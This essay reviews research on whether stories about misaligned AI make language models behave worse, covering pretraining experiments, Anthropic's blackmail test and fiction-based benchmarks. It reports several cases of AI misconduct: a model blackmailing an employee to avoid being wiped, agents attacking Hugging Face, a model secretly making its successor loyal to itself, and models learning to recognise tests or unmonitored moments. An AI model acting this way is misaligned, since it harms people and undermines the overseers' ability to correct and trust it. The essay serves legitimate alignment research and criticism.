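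He says the organisers of these exercises treat a catastrophe as certain, assume that the public will panic, and expect Washington to act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. Journalists then report the exercise as a sign of danger because such serious people are worried. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* fits this description rather well. It presents the threat as so great that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus. But the listing is little evidence of how large the risk is, because lawyers put risks in a prospectus to protect a company from lawsuits by its investors.

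The thirty quiet years are weaker evidence than Lawson suggests. There have been expensive cyberattacks in that time, but nothing like the scenarios. If such a disaster had a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for thirty years would be about 0.1 per cent, so anyone who believed in that rate was almost certainly wrong. But if the chance was 5 per cent, thirty quiet years would happen about 21 per cent of the time, so the record doesn't rule out that rate. The record also covers only human attackers, because agents like those that attacked Hugging Face didn't exist until recently.

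It does count against the prediction of a major event within a year, since people in the same trade have been making similar predictions for decades. This one at least has a date, so anyone can check it in October 2027.

Lawson agrees that planning for disasters is important, but he objects mainly to the audience for the companies' planning. According to the Axios report, that planning is mostly about racing to educate members of Congress. Executives know that regulation can't pass now, and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. Lawson compares this to marketing in which a company pays for research to tell customers what it wants them to know.

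### Who can stop it?

Defenders of rehearsals reply that an exercise can reveal who has authority, and who wrongly believes they have it, whether or not the scenario ever happens. Suppose a facilitator tells a company's staff at three in the morning that agents in a test are passing messages. The engineer on call says the security team can stop the test, and the security team says the decision belongs to research. The alert is invented, but it has exposed a real disagreement about who can stop the test. OpenAI's staff faced a real alert of this kind in June 2026. An exercise in which someone had to phone the Australian government would also have shown, within an hour, that OpenAI had no proper contact there for reporting the Medicare breach.

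One of the exercises on Lawson's list supports the defenders. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team broke into Pentagon networks as a test. When real intruders appeared a few months later, the deputy defense secretary asked his officials who was in charge of the response and reportedly got no answer. By the end of 1998, the Pentagon had created a task force for the job. The real intrusion was part of the reason, and so was the testers' actual success in breaking in, which no story could have shown.

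In a smaller example from June 2024, federal officials, AI developers and cybersecurity companies held their first joint simulation of an attack on an AI system. Participants said that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The government's cybersecurity agency published a playbook for such attacks the following January, drawing on this exercise and a second. This link between an invented crisis and an official document is clearer than any shown for *Dead Reckoning*, though a playbook is a much smaller result than an executive order.

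RAND has now applied its old method to AI. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a series of exercises about the day after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The scenario is called "Robot Insurgency", which sounds like a film title. RAND published an account of the exercises, so outsiders can criticise them.

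The companies haven't done that, and doing it would partly answer Lawson. A company that had used a rehearsal to fix its own procedures could say which decisions nobody had been responsible for and who is responsible for them now. If it can show only a briefing for Congress, his description is probably right.

### Stories about what is inevitable

Finn, who helped to run AI Policy Futures, now thinks that AI companies are themselves practising a kind of science fiction. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he draws on the historian Jill Lepore to describe a contradiction in the case AI's advocates make. They say that the technology is terribly dangerous but they must build it as fast as possible, and that nobody can govern it, so the industry must govern itself. He adds that the singularity, the point at which machines start to go beyond human understanding,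 may be near, "but the IPO is nearer". He thinks that what looks inevitable results from choices people keep making, and would stop if enough of them changed their minds.

The second half of the contradiction has become less accurate now that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for laws or shared limits. Lepore and Finn could answer that the companies are helping to write the rules, which also worries Lawson. Their point about building quickly still applies. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, and each company that says this makes a pause slightly less feasible.

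Oldenburg and Papyshev examine claims of inevitability in three influential texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, predicts human extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen predicts abundance if governments keep out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms such as surveillance and bias, expects AI to deepen existing injustice. Each text presents its own proposal as the only escape: a global off switch, free markets, or power for the communities that AI harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that officials who think in these terms overlook ordinary measures, such as monitoring how a system performs in use and changing its legal category when it causes trouble.

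This is a fair warning about manifestos, but they chose texts meant to make one course of action look necessary. Three technical reports might have looked much less fatalistic. They also use "deterministic" loosely. Someone who says that a bridge will collapse unless engineers repair it isn't claiming that the collapse is inevitable, and the institute's warning about extinction is conditional in the same way. The disagreement is over how many ways of preventing extinction would work.

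Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and mention lobbying and the media as possibilities. The European Union's fixed risk categories may resemble a story about predictable technology because somebody absorbed the story, or because lawyers prefer to work with categories. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the people involved, as Carpenter did with the campaigners. Organisers of exercises could get better evidence by asking each official beforehand to write down when they would shut a system down and who would give the order, then asking again a month later. They could compare the answers with those of officials still waiting to take part.

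## Experiments on what stories do to AI models

A story about a dangerous AI could affect real AI systems without changing any official's mind, because developers train models on text that may include the story. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a text. A model trained on summaries of *2001*, for example, learns to predict trouble when a crew plans to disconnect their ship's computer. That prediction is harmless in itself, but the assistant that developers shape in post-training is also an AI. Where developers haven't shown it what to do, it may act as AIs usually do in the text it learned from.

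*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests thinking of an AI assistant as a character. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them. Anthropic, which published the post, describes HAL 9000 and the Terminator as "baggage" that comes with being an AI. If this is right, cautionary tales could make real AIs slightly more like the machines they warn about, an effect researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

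### Four versions of one model

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, first released in January 2026) compared four models that differed only in the text about AI they had learned from. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

One model learned from ordinary web text. For a second, the researchers used keywords to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines such as HAL negatively, which took out about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus invented documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

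The researchers had AI models write nearly 15 million of these documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, film plots and passages of science fiction. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reprints part of one, an outline for a film called "The Watcher Within". In the film, an AI that monitors another AI in a data centre has to choose between deception and truth, and chooses truth.

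Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, and counted how often it picked the misaligned one. One scenario comes from the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor serve Agent-4. The model has to design its successor, and can either give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model.

The invented documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they help to show whether a model had learned more than the answers to the test. The misalignment rates were:

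| Training text | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Before post-training, adding good examples cut the rate on the matched questions by 36 percentage points, while removing text about AI cut it by only 14. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good documents show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data had hardly any examples of AIs in such situations, good or bad.

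A fair summary is that millions of targeted examples worked better than a crude filter. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including favourable discussion, while the researchers wrote the added documents with these situations in mind. The experiment therefore doesn't quite compare adding good text with removing bad text.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Adding them raised the rate from 45 to 51 per cent on the matched questions and did not raise it on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so neither figure shows a strong tendency either way. The effect was much larger when bad documents made up half of the last billion tokens before post-training, with the rate reaching 74 per cent.

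### Whether the effect lasts

All the models went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations and then more than a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse answers. The final column of the table gives their scores when the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with good examples kept its advantage, but the model with bad examples also ended up safer than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent against the ordinary model's 34.

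Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily in a model that already has a clear idea of it. If so, cautionary tales might even help. But they saw this benefit only when they spread the bad documents through the whole of training. When the documents came at the end, the rate of bad behaviour was still 43 per cent after post-training. They could run each condition only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

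OpenAI repeated part of the experiment in March 2026 on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training. On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where the models acted as agents, all three behaved much the same on average.

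OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that any document about misalignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, which could make later training more effective. It also warns that a model could learn from such documents to recognise tests, in which case a better score might not mean better behaviour. In *The Policy*, the AI system SIGMA may only have learned to look safe, and it would presumably score very well on such tests.

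A lesson learned from documents can disappear quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 documents to teach a small model compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent for a model that had learned from questions and answers on the same subject. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary, unrelated examples. The effect of the good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted through far more post-training, but there were also far more of those examples.

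### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put AI models in invented situations where they could do something terrible. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to have it wiped, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of runs. A year later the company published two posts explaining how it had changed its training: a short one for the public, *Teaching Claude why*, and a longer one for researchers, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

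In the experiment closest to fiction, the researchers took a model that hadn't yet been through post-training. They trained it on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. After some ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed Kyle in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent without the documents and stories. Many of the stories, which weren't about blackmail, showed an AI getting through an awkward conversation with a user, and narrated its thoughts as it set boundaries, stayed calm and avoided being too hard on itself.

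The researchers combined the stories with the documents, so the drop in the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent doesn't show how much the stories contributed. In a smaller experiment, stories alone, about as long as a hundred novels in total, significantly reduced misbehaviour. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misalignment rates by a factor of 1.3 to 3. If the stories had the same effect in the main result, the documents alone would have left the blackmail rate between about 25 and 57 per cent, so the stories may account for anything from a small part of the drop to most of it.

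Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories helped. They tried to portray good mental health, but say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. A comparison with stories about equally admirable humans would show whether the hero has to be an AI.

A separate experiment trained models on example conversations instead of stories, and tested whether they would blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced the average misalignment rate across the three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained the values behind its refusal, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

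The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the user has the ethical problem and the AI only gives advice. These results suggest that a model learns more from the reasons for a decision than from the decision itself. This may be why stories can work, since a narrator can say what a character is thinking.

Anthropic designed the training and tests in these experiments and reported the scores itself, and it would benefit from having solved the problem. It says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence because Anthropic had trained it on temptations very like those in the test. Later models didn't have this training, so their scores are better evidence, but they may have learned about the test, which had become famous by then.

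### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Most readers probably remember the version of the story in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic's own statement on X, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That includes science fiction, but also news reports, forum arguments and research papers about the dangers of AI. The technical post says more specifically that the model "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect such behaviour, but offers this as a hypothesis that none of its experiments test.

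The experiments do support a weaker claim, that the behaviour came from the pretrained model. To test the main alternative, that post-training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training. The misalignment rate fell slightly, whereas accidental rewards should have raised it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so it covered nothing like an agent working alone with access to a company's email. In another test, the model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on playing that character.

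These experiments don't identify which texts caused the bad behaviour, because good stories can improve a model's behaviour even if bad stories didn't cause the problem. Thrillers and television dramas are another possible source, since they often feature human blackmailers. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model treats the test as the beginning of a dramatic story. A secret affair mentioned in the first scene of a story usually matters later, so a model could predict blackmail without having learned anything about evil robots. Non-fiction about AI risk is also a possible source, since it describes machines that resist being shut down.

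Researchers could settle the question by training otherwise identical models, one without fiction about AI, one without non-fiction about AI and one without thrillers, and then giving them all the blackmail test. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out fiction and non-fiction about AI together, so it can't separate their effects. Its models cost only about $35,000 each, but they are too small to work as agents, so a company would have to pay far more to run the experiment on a much larger model.

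The Next Web (2026) makes a different mistake, reporting that the AIs in Anthropic's stories face the same kind of trap as Claude and choose differently. Kutasov and colleagues say the stories weren't aimed at such situations, and the article seems to have confused the stories with the separate set of refusals. This mistake hides the most surprising finding, that stories about other situations helped.

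### Knowing the plot

A model can also recall a fictional machine's action without recommending it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, March 2025) used a language model to recall important decisions by robots and AIs in 824 films, series, novels and science books. The model turned each decision, such as whether HAL should open the doors to an astronaut outside the ship, into a dilemma with several possible actions. People then marked the actions they would accept in a smaller set of dilemmas.

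The fictional machines made an acceptable choice in 21.2 per cent of cases. A current AI model agreed with people 79.4 per cent of the time. This rose to 95.8 per cent when its instructions included a "constitution", a list of rules that the researchers had derived from other works in the collection.

These figures are less impressive than they look. People judged only 264 answers to 51 questions, and Sermanet and colleagues relied on answers where the judges agreed, which leaves out the hardest dilemmas. Even if all 51 fictional decisions counted, the figure of 21.2 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points. They also scored each fictional machine on the one action it took, but scored the AI model on its judgement of several actions, many of them obviously sensible.

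The recalled plots aren't always right, either. In the benchmark, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, whereas in *The Terminator* it sees people as a threat to itself. The mistake matters little for a test of values, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to the films.

It is also much easier for a model to agree with people about HAL than to behave well. When the researchers used a hostile prompt to push the model towards bad choices, its score without the rules fell to 23.3 per cent, hardly better than the fictional machines' score. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that the attack was out of bounds.

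### Should writers stop?

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has had to answer the charge that warnings could cause what they warn about. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training affects a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that Claude 4 mostly behaves like a helpful assistant and not like the Terminator. Claude 4 was an unlucky example, since Claude Opus 4 did so badly in the blackmail test, and Anthropic now blames the pretrained model for that. But the AI Futures Project also predicted that training on hard tasks would make AIs care too much about success, which fits the attack on Hugging Face well. OpenAI had rewarded some cheating in training, so fiction isn't needed to explain why its agents pursued a test score.

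They also call anything they write "a drop in the ocean", and simple arithmetic supports this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the bad documents spread through the main stage of training came to about 5 billion tokens and raised the misalignment rate by six points. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so the documents were as long as about 38,000 novels. If the effect were proportional to length, one novel would raise the rate by less than 0.0002 points.

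A famous story would influence AI models more, because reviewers, fans and critics repeat its plot thousands of times. An accurate story might also have more influence. The AI Futures Project admits in a footnote that if its scenario came true in detail, an AI might identify with the AI in the story.

The 14-point gain from filtering suggests that the whole body of writing about AI affects models more than any one novel does. But no author can control that whole, and developers choose which parts of it to train on. Developers therefore seem more responsible than novelists, a little like the fleet in "The Cold Equations", which is more to blame than Marilyn Cross for the door it left unguarded.

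Tice and colleagues also based their questions on warnings about AI risk, including *AI 2027*, and then wrote their good examples to fit those questions. Without the warnings, they would have had much less idea which situations to cover.

Developers have at least three ways to reduce any harm without asking writers to stop:

- **Filtering.** Once a model had good examples, removing other text about AI reduced its misalignment rate only from 9 to 7 per cent after post-training. A broad filter also removes knowledge that users want, since a model without it couldn't discuss *2001*. Tice and colleagues see a better case for removing detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when nobody is watching. That would affect research papers more than novels.
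- **Labelling.** A developer could mark each cautionary tale as a warning. Anthropic has some indirect evidence for this. It found that training a model to cheat no longer made it malicious in other ways if the instructions had asked it to cheat, and compares this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. But a label could backfire. A model might learn that AIs are evil only in fiction, and then mistake a strange situation at a real company for fiction.
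- **More varied stories.** Here the evidence conflicts. Anthropic's stories helped, but when Tice and colleagues tried stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, the results were much worse than with their targeted documents.

The two teams used different models and tests, so their results on stories may conflict for more than one reason. One likely reason is that in Tice and colleagues' stories, the AI was often a minor character in a long plot and seldom faced a serious choice. Anthropic's stories described more of what the AI was thinking and why.

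That suggests a story could serve both purposes if its AI faces a real temptation, understands why it is tempting and turns it down for reasons readers can follow. For example, HAL could have noticed that its orders conflicted and told the crew. The audience would still have learned that the people who gave those orders had made a dangerous mistake. Novelists don't need to write such stories to help train models, because developers can already generate millions of them.
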